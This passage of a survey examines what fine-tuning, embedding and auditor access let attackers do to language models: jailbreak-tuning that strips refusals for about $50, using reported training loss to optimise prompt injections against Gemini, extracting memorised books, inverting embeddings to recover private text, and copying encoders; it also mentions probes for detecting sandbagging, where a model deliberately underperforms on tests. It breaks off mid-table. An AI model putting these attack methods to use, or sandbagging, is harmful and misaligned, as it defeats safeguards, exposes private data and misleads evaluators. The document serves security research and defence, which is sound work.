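Unlike sampling settings, which affect only what a model writes, a fine-tuning endpoint lets a customer change the model's weights, though without seeing them. It's hard to say whether this puts the customer closer to someone who can only send prompts or to someone who holds a copy of the model. Papers also label the access differently. Labunets and colleagues call it gray-box. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls it black-box and lists it separately from white-box access to the parameters.

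A fine-tuning endpoint gives an attacker a modified model, a measurement from training, and a way to extract text that the original model memorised. These help with different attacks, so it makes sense to look at the evidence for each separately.

### A changed model

Providers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but further training can undo this. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that as few as 10 harmful examples could break a model's safety training, and that harmless examples could also weaken it (summarised in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026). Also in 2023, Pelrine and colleagues examined OpenAI's newer interfaces in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*.

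Both papers are now mainly of historical interest because providers have replaced the models and changed their safeguards. The finding about harmless data has held up better. Li and colleagues saw the same effect in their own tests of open models.

*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen et al., 2025) tested the strongest models that customers could fine-tune at the time. These included five OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1, three Google Gemini models, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which Amazon offered for fine-tuning. Murphy and colleagues trained the models on harmful questions and answers, with a jailbreak prompt added to each question, and then used the same jailbreak on the trained models. OpenAI and Amazon screened customers' training data, but the researchers got past the screening, as others had before.

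They sent each model 60 harmful requests. Another model scored the answers from 0 (useless) to 1 (as useful as possible), counting both willingness and quality.

| Attack | Score |
|---|---|
| Several strong jailbreak prompts, no training | Below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash, below 0.5 on the other models |
| Training GPT-4o on harmful examples alone | About 0.35 |
| Training with the most effective type of jailbreak | 0.8 or more |

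The average job cost $50 and took one and a half to four hours. In several cases, newer models were more vulnerable than older ones.

Jailbreak prompts often make a model's answers worse as well as more compliant. Murphy and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, to test whether fine-tuning also makes answers worse. GPT-4.1 mini scored lower after every kind of fine-tuning, but the other three OpenAI models tested scored about as well as before. This makes sense if the training mostly removes refusals. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that models already have a lot of harmful knowledge from their original training, so attackers often don't need to teach them anything.

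These scores don't show how much harm the trained models could do. The scoring model judged whether an answer was specific and convincing, without checking whether it was correct, and MMLU contains no harmful tasks. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

Still, for an attacker who wants a model that answers harmful questions, the endpoint seems to provide most of what the weights would. The fine-tuned model is close to the helpful-only version that a provider might give a trusted evaluator, but the customer makes it for about $50.

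### A training signal

Labunets and colleagues used the endpoint without wanting a changed model at all. They wanted the number that the service reports during training.

The customer uploads a prompt and the answer they would like the model to give. The usual training loss measures how improbable that answer is. For an answer of m tokens,

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₘ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the i-th token after the prompt and the earlier tokens. Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Their product is 0.02 and the loss is 3.91. If a different prompt raises the last probability to 0.2, the loss falls to 3.22, and the customer knows that the new prompt brings the model closer to the chosen answer.

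Training normally changes the weights, so the reported loss is measured on a model that keeps changing. If the customer sets the learning rate close to zero, the weights hardly change, and the loss gives the customer something close to the original model's log-probability for the training text.

In one respect, the training loss is more useful to an attacker than ordinary log-probabilities. OpenAI's interface returns log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens, while a training loss covers any answer the customer chooses, however unlikely. Some providers had restricted log-probabilities partly to make such attacks harder, but the training service revealed much of the information they had withheld.

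Google didn't document how it calculated the loss for its Gemini models. Labunets and colleagues compared the reported figures with average log-probabilities from Vertex AI, another Google service, and concluded that

reported loss ≈ K(x) + loss

where K(x) is an unknown amount that depends on the prompt x. With a long answer, the true loss is large and K(x) hardly matters. With a short one, the reported loss is a noisier guide. When the researchers compared ten slightly different prompts for the same short answer, the prompt with the lowest reported loss was usually among the best few by log-probability.

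They used this signal to improve 40 handwritten prompt injections from a public benchmark. They searched for extra text to put around each injection, keeping changes that lowered the loss. As a control, they ran the same search with random numbers in place of the loss.

| Attack | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original injections | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| Search guided by random numbers | 61.3% | 43.8% |
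| Search guided by the training loss | 82.0% | 65.3% |

The headline range of 65% to 82% therefore overstates what the endpoint contributed. Many injections worked without any search, and the random search helped too, probably because it also tested its results on the model and kept the best. The loss accounts for slightly more than half of the total gain, about 21 percentage points on each model.

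Success also depended on the attacker's goal. Injections that tried to send users to a fake password-reset page worked only about 10% to 20% of the time. When the researchers reused their injections on Gemini 2.0 Flash, more than 80% worked, but injections from the random search did about as well.

Someone with the weights could search more efficiently by following the gradient, while the endpoint's customer has to try many changes and compare the results. Searching through the endpoint took 90 training jobs per injection, or about 15 hours for Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours for Gemini 1.5 Flash. But Google didn't charge for fine-tuning at the time, and all the attacks together cost less than $10.

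Better access doesn't guarantee a better result. According to Labunets and colleagues, Google's own testers had internal access to Gemini 1.5 Flash and used 15 million queries, but their injections succeeded at most 9% of the time. This result isn't directly comparable with that of Labunets and colleagues, because Google sought text that would work in many situations, while they tailored theirs to each case.

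The researchers reported the problem to Google on November 18, 2024. In early April 2025, Google set a minimum learning rate, so that training would noticeably change the model, and a minimum batch size of four, so that customers could no longer match a loss to a single example. OpenAI had started enforcing a higher minimum learning rate around January 2025, but the researchers didn't know why. Such limits can also make fine-tuning worse for honest customers, since the best learning rate depends on the dataset and low rates often make training more stable.

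An attacker can also use the training loss to harm people who don't use the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning changes only the customer's own copy, but an injection developed with the training loss works against the original model, and so against other people's assistants. In the security game with a Tune oracle, this attacker could win even if only attacks on the original model counted.

### Memorised text

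Chat models rarely recite their training data when asked to continue a passage, because their later training teaches them to behave like assistants. Nasr and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning interface to reverse some of that training in ChatGPT. The fine-tuned model then produced pieces of *New York Times* articles that it had memorised before fine-tuning. The researchers counted only matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because a shorter match could be a coincidence. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026), by one of the co-authors, describes the work.

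Liu and colleagues tried to extract whole books. They cut each book into passages of 300 to 500 words, had GPT-4o write a plot summary of each passage, and fine-tuned models to turn the summaries back into the original text. They then gave the models summaries of books that weren't in the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through the providers' own services, and DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, through a service called Tinker.

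GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning the models produced passages of up to about 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors, and fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels had a similar effect in a test on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Fine-tuning on synthetic stories had much less effect. The reproduced text therefore probably came from the models' original training.

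The claim that drew the most attention, that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, is much weaker. Liu and colleagues made 100 attempts at every passage and counted a word as recovered if it fell within any match of five or more words. Cooper objects that five words is far too short and that a model could assemble such matches from names and phrases in the summary. In the test with synthetic stories, GPT-4o's score on *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% to 19.4%, while its longest match stayed at 18 words.

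The current version of the paper breaks the matches down by length, which Cooper had criticised an earlier version for not doing.

| Fine-tuned on | Average share of book covered | Covered words in matches of 5–9 words | Covered words in matches of 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different author | 48.5% | 76.6% | 5.6% |
| The same author | 35.2% | 89.8% | 1.7% |

On these figures, matches of 50 or more words cover about 3% of an average book in the first row and less than 1% in the second. For GPT-4o, however, long matches covered 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% of *The Hunger Games*. Liu and colleagues also added controls that compare the books with unrelated text, which help rule out coincidence. As Cooper suggests, books published after the models were trained would provide a better test for leaks from the summaries.

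This attack is more useful for showing that a model memorised a book, which matters in copyright cases. It isn't a practical way to read a book for free, because the attacker needs a copy both to write the summaries and to find the genuine passages in the output. Cooper estimates that the answers from GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500 for 81 books, or roughly $140 each, compared with about $300 in total for the fine-tuning.

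Attackers can also extract long passages of books without fine-tuning. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), which Cooper co-wrote, reports such extracts from four commercial models, only some of which needed a jailbreak.

An attacker who has the weights may be able to get more. Liu and colleagues ran their test on three versions of Llama-3.1-405B, whose developer published the weights from both before and after safety training. The base model scored as high as 92%. The version trained to follow instructions scored 10.5% to 24.5%, and fine-tuning raised this to between 49.7% and 80.3%. These scores use the same five-word rule, so the exact percentages mean little, but the longest match from the base model was 2,680 words. Fine-tuning seems to recover much, but not all, of what the base model would have revealed, and the provider of a closed model can withhold the base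 model.

### What the customer still lacks

| | Fine-tuning customer | Holder of open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the weights | No | Yes |
| Activations and gradients | No | Yes |
| Ways to change the model | Training data and a few settings | Any |
| Provider's filters | Usually still apply | Don't apply |
| Records | Provider can log uploads and prompts | Nobody else need see them |
| Duration | Until the provider ends the service | As long as they keep a copy |
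| Hardware | Provider's | Their own or rented |

A fine-tuning endpoint doesn't give customers access to the model's activations, which rules out some attacks. Kuo and colleagues tested open models that their developers had given extra protection against harmful fine-tuning. They removed part of the internal representation linked to refusals, supplied the opening of the answer, or did both, without any fine-tuning. Success rates rose from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. An endpoint's customer can't edit the model's internal representations, and can supply an opening only if the provider allows prefill. Kuo and colleagues add that someone with the weights can combine and adapt attacks in ways that a hosted model doesn't permit.

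For many attackers, it makes little difference whether they can edit the weights or only fine-tune through the endpoint. Both may work about equally well for getting a model that doesn't refuse, for example. The difference matters more to someone who wants to copy the model, because a fine-tuning customer gets only answers and loss values. For that goal, the customer's position is still much closer to the stranger's.

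The provider's filters also limit what a fine-tuned model can do, because they still check what it writes. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned an empty answer, with a notice that the system had stopped the model for reciting a book.

A provider can also use its control over the service to defend the model with a method called BackdoorAlign. The provider adds a few examples of safe answers to the customer's training data, each beginning with a secret string of 150 random tokens. It later puts the same string in front of every prompt, which triggers the safe behaviour. Eleven examples were enough to restore safety almost to its original level. This is essentially a backdoor used for defence, and it works only if the customer doesn't know the string and can't remove it. It wouldn't work for open weights, because their holder controls the whole input.

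Murphy and colleagues still consider defence against fine-tuning attacks an unsolved problem. But when someone finds a better defence, the provider of a closed model can apply it to every customer, as Google did with its limits on learning rate and batch size. Nobody can update a copy of the weights that is already on someone else's computer.

Logging probably deters attackers less than it seems to. Labunets and colleagues say a provider couldn't distinguish their training jobs from ordinary ones, and turning plot summaries into prose is a plausible task for a writing assistant. A provider might notice the scale of an attack more easily than its content. Cooper estimates that the book experiments took about two million requests to GPT-4o.

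### OpenAI's withdrawal

Customers depend on the provider to keep offering fine-tuning, and OpenAI is now ending its self-serve service in three steps, according to its page of retired products. OpenAI launched the service for GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and reported that by April 2024 thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models.

| Date | Who loses the ability to start new training jobs |
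|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model |
| July 2, 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| January 6, 2027 | All remaining self-serve customers |

Existing fine-tuned models remain available only as long as their base models, which is until January 14, 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Someone who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last possible day will therefore be able to use the result for about a week, unless OpenAI agrees to keep it running.

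OpenAI's page gives no reason for the withdrawal. Tessl, which sells developer tools, reports that an email to customers cited the reduced need for fine-tuning with OpenAI's newest models. There is no sign that OpenAI acted because of the attacks, but the withdrawal removes all three of the endpoint's uses for an attacker, including the training signal.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service had already fallen behind its main models. A customer wrote on OpenAI's forum, in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, that only versions of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini could still be fine-tuned. An attacker with an endpoint may therefore have had to choose between a weaker model they could train and a stronger one they could only prompt.

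Other companies have continued to offer fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues used Google's service to train Gemini 2.5 Pro for a March 2026 paper, and Amazon offered fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku when Murphy and colleagues ran their tests in 2025. Thinking Machines' service, Tinker, trains open-weight models on its own hardware. Customers can also download the weights of a model like DeepSeek-V3.1 elsewhere, so Tinker mostly saves them from having to find enough computers.

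### Testing both kinds of access on one model

None of these studies directly compares a fine-tuning customer with someone who holds the weights. Murphy and colleagues trained both closed and open models, but the open ones were the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, so a difference in the results could come from the model instead of the access. Liu and colleagues' comparison of Llama versions is closer to a direct test, but it covers only memorised text and doesn't involve a commercial endpoint with its usual restrictions.

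A matched test would give three teams the same model, goal, time and money. One team could only send prompts, one could also use the endpoint, and one would have the weights. If P, E and W are their success rates, the customer's position between the other two is

(E − P) / (W − P)

A result near 0 would mean that the endpoint gives a customer little more power than a stranger has, and a result near 1 would mean that it gives almost as much power as the weights. For example, if the stranger, customer and weights teams succeeded 45%, 85% and 90% of the time, respectively, the result would be 0.89. Each goal would need its own test, since the customer could easily score near 1 for misuse and near 0 for copying.

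The measure of success also has to allow for higher scores when attackers have the weights. Murphy and colleagues' best attacks already scored close to the maximum, so a team with the weights could hardly have done better. Checking whether the harmful answers are correct would be more informative, although it is difficult to do safely. As with other white-box tests, the result would also depend on the quality of that team's attacks.

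Researchers could run a version of this test now on DeepSeek-V3.1 by giving one team access through Tinker and another the downloaded weights. This would show how much the interface itself limits an attacker, but it wouldn't include the filters and upload checks of a company like OpenAI or Google. The provider of a closed model would have to include those by running the test itself or letting outsiders use the weights on its premises.

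## What embedding endpoints reveal

An embedding endpoint takes a text and returns a list of numbers, or *vector*. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small returns 1,536 numbers and Mistral's mistral-embed returns 1,024, however long the text is. Unlike a fine-tuning endpoint, an embedding endpoint doesn't let customers change a model.

The model behind the endpoint is an *encoder*. Its developers train it to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. Software usually measures this by *cosine similarity*:

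cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96.

Companies mostly use these vectors for search. They cut their documents into passages, embed each passage and store the vectors in a *vector database*. When someone asks a question, the system embeds it too and returns the passages with the closest vectors. Some companies send only the vectors to an outside host and keep the text themselves, assuming that nobody can recover the text from the vectors.

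Embedding endpoints expose the provider and the people whose text is embedded to different attackers. Anyone with an ordinary account can collect an encoder's outputs and train an imitation on them, which harms the provider. An attacker who wants to reconstruct other people's text needs the vectors for that text, and might get them by breaking into a database that stores them or by running one.

### Guess, embed, compare, correct

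In *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, Song and Raghunathan (2020) recovered between 50% and 70% of the words in a text from its vector, but not their order. They could also identify a text's author after seeing just a handful of labelled vectors.

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered whole sentences. Their method, vec2text, works like this:

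1. A language model trained on pairs of texts and vectors guesses the text behind the stolen vector.
2. The attacker sends the guess to the encoder and gets its vector.
3. The attacker subtracts this vector from the stolen one.
4. A second language model receives both vectors, the difference and the guess, and writes a better guess.

The attacker repeats the last three steps until the vectors match or the guesses stop improving. In one example, the hidden text was a sentence about the German artist Nabo Gass:

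| Round | Date and place of birth in the guess | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974, Erlangen | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954, Egeland | 0.99 |
| 3 | 25 August 1954, Ebingen | 0.99 |
| 4 | 25 August, 1954, Ebingen | 1.00 |

The third guess lacked only a comma.

Morris and colleagues tested the method on GTR-base, an open encoder, and on OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. They allowed 50 rounds and tracked several guesses at once.

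| Encoder and texts | Average length | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, Wikipedia | 32 tokens | 92% |
| ada-002, web passages | 32 tokens | 60.9% |
| ada-002, web passages | 81 tokens | 8% |

They also tested Vec2text on hospital notes in which other researchers had replaced the real names with fake ones. They cut each note to 32 tokens, or about 24 words, and used only notes that contained a name. Vec2text recovered 89% of the full names and 26% of the notes exactly. Many of the other reconstructions were close but had a misspelt name or a garbled abbreviation.

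The attack needed only modest amounts of money and computing power. Morris and colleagues put the cost of embedding 5 million passages with ada-002 at $35, and their slowest model took about two days to train on four graphics processors (GPUs).

In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis and Langerak (2025) independently reproduced the method's main results with only minor differences. They also recovered some real leaked passwords from their embeddings, which is surprising because a password has little meaning for an encoder to capture.

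In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text for newer commercial encoders and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. With only five rounds of correction, it recovered the exact text, ignoring capitalization, of 47.4% of health-related requests embedded with text-embedding-3-small, 31.6% with mistral-embed and 14.8% with GTR-base. For general requests, the rates were 24.5%, 18.5% and 11.1%, respectively.

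So newer encoders aren't necessarily safer. But Elaasar and Lopes trained each attack only once, and they caution that another attack might rank the encoders differently. Health-related requests may have been easier to attack because many follow stock phrases, so the result doesn't show that medical text in general is more exposed.

### An attack that needs no training

Vec2text needs a new pair of trained models for every encoder. ZSinvert, introduced in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025), avoids this. A language model builds texts one token at a time, proposing 30 possible next tokens for each of 30 unfinished texts. The attacker embeds all the results and keeps the 30 closest to the stolen vector. In later passes, the attacker starts from the best text so far and searches for similar sentences. A separate model, which needs training only once,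 then tidies the wording. It worked on encoders it hadn't seen in training.

ZSinvert took about 90 seconds per web passage on one GPU. Its reconstructions were less exact than vec2text's, with a word-overlap score (F1) of 50 to 60 out of 100. But when Zhang and colleagues tried it on emails from the energy company Enron, more than 80% of the reconstructions revealed something about the original, according to GPT-4.

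The method needs far fewer queries than vec2text to attack a single vector. Its settings imply up to 900 queries per token in each pass, or about 260,000 for a 32-token text over nine passes. Vec2text needs about 5 million queries for training, then at most a few thousand per text. An attacker with more than about 20 vectors from the same encoder would therefore use fewer queries with vec2text.

### Vectors without the encoder

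Both methods depend on querying the encoder. To see how much this matters, Morris and colleagues trained a version of vec2text that corrected its guesses without embedding them. After 50 rounds, it recovered 4.2% of texts exactly, compared with 52% for a version that could embed each guess to check it. The weaker version was still trained on vectors from the encoder, so an attacker using it must have had access at some point.

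In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who has a large set of vectors but doesn't know which encoder made them and can never query it. The attacker knows only that the vectors represent English text, and has a different encoder to experiment with.

Their method, vec2vec, translates vectors from the unknown encoder's space into the attacker's. It needs no text that both encoders have embedded, because different encoders tend to arrange texts in similar patterns. If two texts are close together in one space, they are usually close together in the other. Jha and colleagues train the translator to meet three conditions:

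- Translated vectors should be hard to tell from real vectors in the new space.
- Translating a vector there and back should return roughly the original.
- The distances between texts should stay about the same.

The attacker can then study the translated vectors with their own encoder. In one test between two quite different encoders, using a million vectors from each, the correct match was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated vector 92% of the time. The figure fell to 81% with only 50,000 vectors from the unknown encoder and to 1% with 10,000, so an attacker who steals a small database may not be able to translate it accurately.

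Jha and colleagues also tried to identify the topics of tweets and the diseases in medical records. For tweets, the attacker had one guess from 19 topics. For medical records, the attacker had ten guesses from 2,673 diseases and needed at least one to be right. The ranges below cover pairs of encoders built on different base models.

| What the attacker uses | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|
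| The original encoder | 24–34% | 76–100% |
| Translated vectors | 24–37% | 9–36% |
| Untranslated vectors | 4–22% | 3–20% |

Losing access to the encoder made almost no difference for tweets but a large one for medical records. This is probably because the translator was trained on Wikipedia passages, which have little in common with medical records.

In the experiments, the translator learned from Wikipedia passages embedded by both encoders. A real thief would have only the stolen vectors from one encoder and would need to choose public texts to embed with the other. A thief who knew that the vectors came from a hospital could choose medical texts, while one who knew only the language would have to guess. Knowing the kind of text might therefore make up for some of the missing access, although these experiments don't measure how much.

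The email results understate the advantage of querying the original encoder, which often lets an attacker recover the actual sentence. Without querying it, Jha and colleagues' attacker revealed something about up to 80% of 50 Enron emails, close to the figure for ZSinvert. But the 80% was for the best pair of encoders, and a language model again decided whether a reconstruction revealed anything. In one example counted as a success, a list of trades sent to someone called John became a vague remark about future transactions and "John G".

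An attacker can also use a small set of leaked texts and their vectors instead of querying the encoder. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) describes an earlier method, TEIA, that works this way. TEIA's reconstructions were poor, scoring 0.22 out of 1 for word overlap on one set of OpenAI vectors.

An attacker who can query the encoder dominates one who can't, if both have the same knowledge. If the attacker without query access knows more about the texts, neither dominates the other. As with other customer data, having the model's weights isn't enough to recover the texts, because the attacker also needs the stolen vectors to reconstruct them from.

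### Longer texts

The most alarming results come from very short texts. Zhang and colleagues used only the first 32 tokens of each document in their main tests. By contrast, AnythingLLM, a document-search program that Raelijohn and colleagues used, splits documents into passages of 1,000 tokens by default.

An encoder represents every text with the same number of values, so longer texts get fewer values per token. text-embedding-3-small gives 48 values per token for a 32-token text but only about 1.5 for a 1,000-token passage. Morris and colleagues' results already show that longer texts are harder to recover. Exact recovery from ada-002 fell from 60.9% to 8% when the average length rose from 32 to 81 tokens. In tests on other collections, they recovered 66% of very short questions exactly but only about half the words in 128-token news articles.

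Reconstructed text preserves the general subject better than the wording. *Rep2Text* (2025) reconstructed texts from a language model's internal state at the last token. This state is similar to an embedding, but an endpoint doesn't return it. The word-overlap score fell from 0.46 for 16 tokens to 0.30 for 256, but the score for recovering the topic was still 0.68 at 256 tokens.

So the 92% figure has little bearing on contracts or full medical histories. It is more relevant to search queries, chat messages and short database records, which can be just as private. Even for a long document, the topic alone may be sensitive if the attacker knows whose document it is.

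### Protecting stored vectors

The simplest defence is to add random noise to each vector before storing it. Morris and colleagues measured the effect on search and on vec2text, using GTR-base and texts cut to 32 tokens. They scored search with NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant results appear near the top. They scored reconstruction with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the words and short phrases match the original text.

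| Noise added to each number | Search score | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

Noise of 0.01 ruined most reconstructions and lowered the search score by only 2%. But Morris and colleagues pointed out that the attacker in this test had trained on clean vectors and made no allowance for the noise.

*Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker who accounts for noise. The attacker can query only a noisy version of the encoder, so the vector for each guess and the stolen vector both contain noise, which makes them harder to compare. For a vector of 768 numbers, noise of 0.01 per number moves each vector by about 0.28, and together the two add about 0.39 to the difference between them. As the guesses improve, noise makes up a growing share of that difference.

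They therefore trained a model, using only noisy vectors, to remove some of the noise from both vectors before comparing them. The attacker needs to know how much noise the defender adds, but can estimate this to within about 1% by embedding the same text ten times.

| Attack on GTR-base vectors | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| Vec2text, no noise | 62.5 |
| Vec2text trained on clean vectors, noise of 0.01 | 13.5 |
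| Vec2text trained on noisy vectors, noise of 0.01 | 19.2 |
| With noise removal, noise of 0.01 | 48.8 |

The new attack reached 78% of the noise-free score. Doubling the noise to 0.02 only lowered its score to 39.7. These tests used outputs of up to 32 tokens. On news articles averaging 61 tokens, the attack scored about 8, but vec2text scored only 10 on them even without noise.

A defender can instead aim the noise at particular sensitive information. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) reports that SPARSE, which does this, cut leakage from 60% to 19% on a set of sentence pairs. The score for ordinary use of the vectors fell from about 74% to 65%. Two older methods reduced leakage less and lowered that score further, to 60%.

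Rounding also adds error to the vectors, and it saves storage. Seputis and Langerak found that storing each number in 8 bits made vec2text much less effective while preserving search quality. However, they used vec2text models that Morris and colleagues had trained on unrounded vectors. Given what happened with noise, relying on rounding would be risky until someone tests it against an attacker who has trained on rounded vectors.

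Other defences transform the vectors with a secret. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes earlier work that multiplied every vector by a secret number. This hides very little, because it doesn't change a vector's direction and the attacker can rescale it to length 1. Rotating all the vectors in the same secret way hides more. It also leaves every similarity unchanged, so search works as well as before if the system rotates the queries too.

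Protecting embeddings with a secret rotation requires a safe place to store the rotation. In *Ghost Vectors* (2026), vec2text's word-overlap score on 500 rotated vectors was only 0.073 out of 1. An attacker who read the rotation from the server's configuration and reversed it would score 0.215, about the same as with no defence. Someone who stole the vectors but not the rotation might still make progress, because rotated vectors look like the output of an unknown encoder, and vec2vec can translate such output.

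Users had already deleted the vectors in that experiment. Some databases only mark a vector as deleted and leave the numbers in storage. *Ghost Vectors* proposes encrypting the vectors and regularly changing and destroying the keys, so that old copies become unreadable. Ordinary encryption doesn't reduce search quality, because the decrypted vectors are identical to the originals. But the system usually has to decrypt the vectors to compare them, so encryption protects better against disk theft than against a dishonest host.

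Limiting who can query the encoder is less useful, because anyone can download GTR-base and commercial providers sell access to their encoders widely. Keeping the encoder's name secret may not work either. Raelijohn and colleagues identified which of 13 encoders a search system used just by comparing the documents it returned with those each encoder would return. Random strings of letters worked well as queries. The method requires the document collection to be public and the encoder to be on the attacker's list of candidates.

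Returning only documents above a minimum similarity could block most of these queries. At a threshold of 0.75, no random string could identify the encoder, and only 8 of 7,433 ordinary questions could when the system returned three documents. But the harm to search varied greatly between encoders. Search with e5-large-v2 got no worse, while the share of relevant documents found with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 fell from 97% to 39%.

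Restricting access to the stored vectors has no such drawback. Morris and colleagues recommend protecting vectors as carefully as the text they came from, and Zhang and colleagues advise against giving them to a host that the owner wouldn't trust with the documents.

### Copying the encoder

A provider can't keep its vectors from customers, because they are what it sells. To imitate an encoder f, a customer embeds many texts and trains a model g of their own to make

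|g(x) − f(x)|²

as small as possible on average. Each answer contains far more information than a chatbot's next token. A vector of 1,536 numbers at 16 bits each holds up to 24,576 bits, compared with at most 15 for a token in the earlier LLaMA example.

*StolenEncoder* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2022) copied image encoders, including OpenAI's CLIP and one that Clarifai offers as a paid service. The copies worked about as well as the originals and took much less data and computing than training an encoder from scratch. The defences tested in the paper weren't enough to prevent the copying.

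*Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) copied text encoders from OpenAI and Cohere. Its copies started from BERT, a small public language model, and one learned from both companies' encoders at once. Raelijohn and colleagues report that such copies keep most of the originals' search performance.

The number of queries needed depends on the encoder and on how good the copy has to be, but the price of queries is unlikely to stop anyone. An imitator needs pairs of texts and vectors, and Morris and colleagues priced 5 million of them at $35. Some attackers may face tighter limits. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025), which extends copying to encoders for networks of linked data, includes an attacker who has a fixed number of queries and must choose them carefully.

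This is copying in the looser sense from the first section, since it reproduces what an encoder does without revealing its weights or design. That is enough for someone who wants to avoid the provider's fees or sell a rival service. A copy can also help an attacker write web pages that rank highly in searches that use the original. Someone with stolen vectors could test guesses on a copy, where the provider can't log them.

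Since providers can't easily prevent copying, some researchers try to make it detectable. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) studies watermarks for this purpose. With one of them, EmbMarker, the provider shifts the vectors of certain trigger texts towards a secret target. A model trained on those vectors learns the same shift, so the provider can send the trigger texts to a suspected copy and check for it.

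A thief can try to hide the watermark by rotating every vector the copy produces, which doesn't affect its search results. *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* (2025) proposes a test designed to work despite the rotation. Such tests could help a provider prove that a rival's service is a copy, but only if the provider can query it, so they are of little use against a private copy.

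## Whether access for auditors widens the attack surface

Auditors may ask a provider for access to things that customers cannot buy, such as activations, gradients and versions of the model without safeguards. Auditors argue that this access reveals dangers that prompting misses. Security staff worry that a thief could steal this access, a dishonest auditor could misuse it, or a rival could use it to learn how to rebuild the model.

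Both sides may be right. If so, a company has to ask whether auditors find enough through the access to justify what it exposes. The answer could differ for each kind of access.

### Reading and writing activations

An auditor who can read activations, the intermediate values inside a model, can train a *probe*, a small classifier that looks for a pattern in them. If h is the list of activations at some layer, a simple probe computes

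score = w · h + b

where the auditor chooses w and b so that the score is high for one kind of example and low for another. Charnock and colleagues suggest that probes may help to identify *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A sandbagging model and an incapable one can give the same wrong answer, so the text alone may not tell them apart.

An auditor who can write activations replaces the activations h with h + c, where c is a list of numbers the auditor chooses, and runs the rest of the model on the result. This tests whether a pattern affects what the model does, which a probe can't show. The weights stay the same, and the effect ends when the auditor stops adding c. But such edits can weaken refusals, as Kuo and colleagues found with open models. Write access therefore carries some of the misuse risk of fine-tuning, and the provider has no uploaded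 training data to screen.

Reading is the safer of the two for misuse, but it could be very useful for copying. In the toy model from the section on log-probabilities, a customer who saw only logits couldn't recover the output matrix exactly. An auditor who also sees the hidden states can. Token A has a logit of 3 when h = (3, 1) and a logit of 1 when h = (1, 2). If A's row of the matrix is (a, b), then

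3a + b = 3 and a + 2b = 1

so a = 1 and b = 0, which is the correct row. For a model with a width of 4,096, the auditor would need 4,096 independent hidden states instead of two, and rounding would add small errors. The same method works for any layer that simply multiplies its input by a matrix, provided the auditor can read the values on both sides of it.

This calculation describes a hypothetical attack. A provider could make such an attack much harder by releasing activations from only a few layers, or by running the auditor's probe itself and returning only the scores.

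### What tampering found that prompts missed

The most direct evidence for deeper access comes from *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used eight methods of *unlearning*, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a model, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They aimed to suppress biology knowledge that could have dangerous uses. They had 65 models in total, eight versions from each method and one that other researchers had released.

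They then used 11 attacks to try to bring the knowledge back. Five attacks searched for prompts, two altered embeddings or activations, and four altered the weights. The table gives the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice biology test for the best version from four of the methods. The original model scored 0.70, and guessing would score 0.25.

| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
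|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
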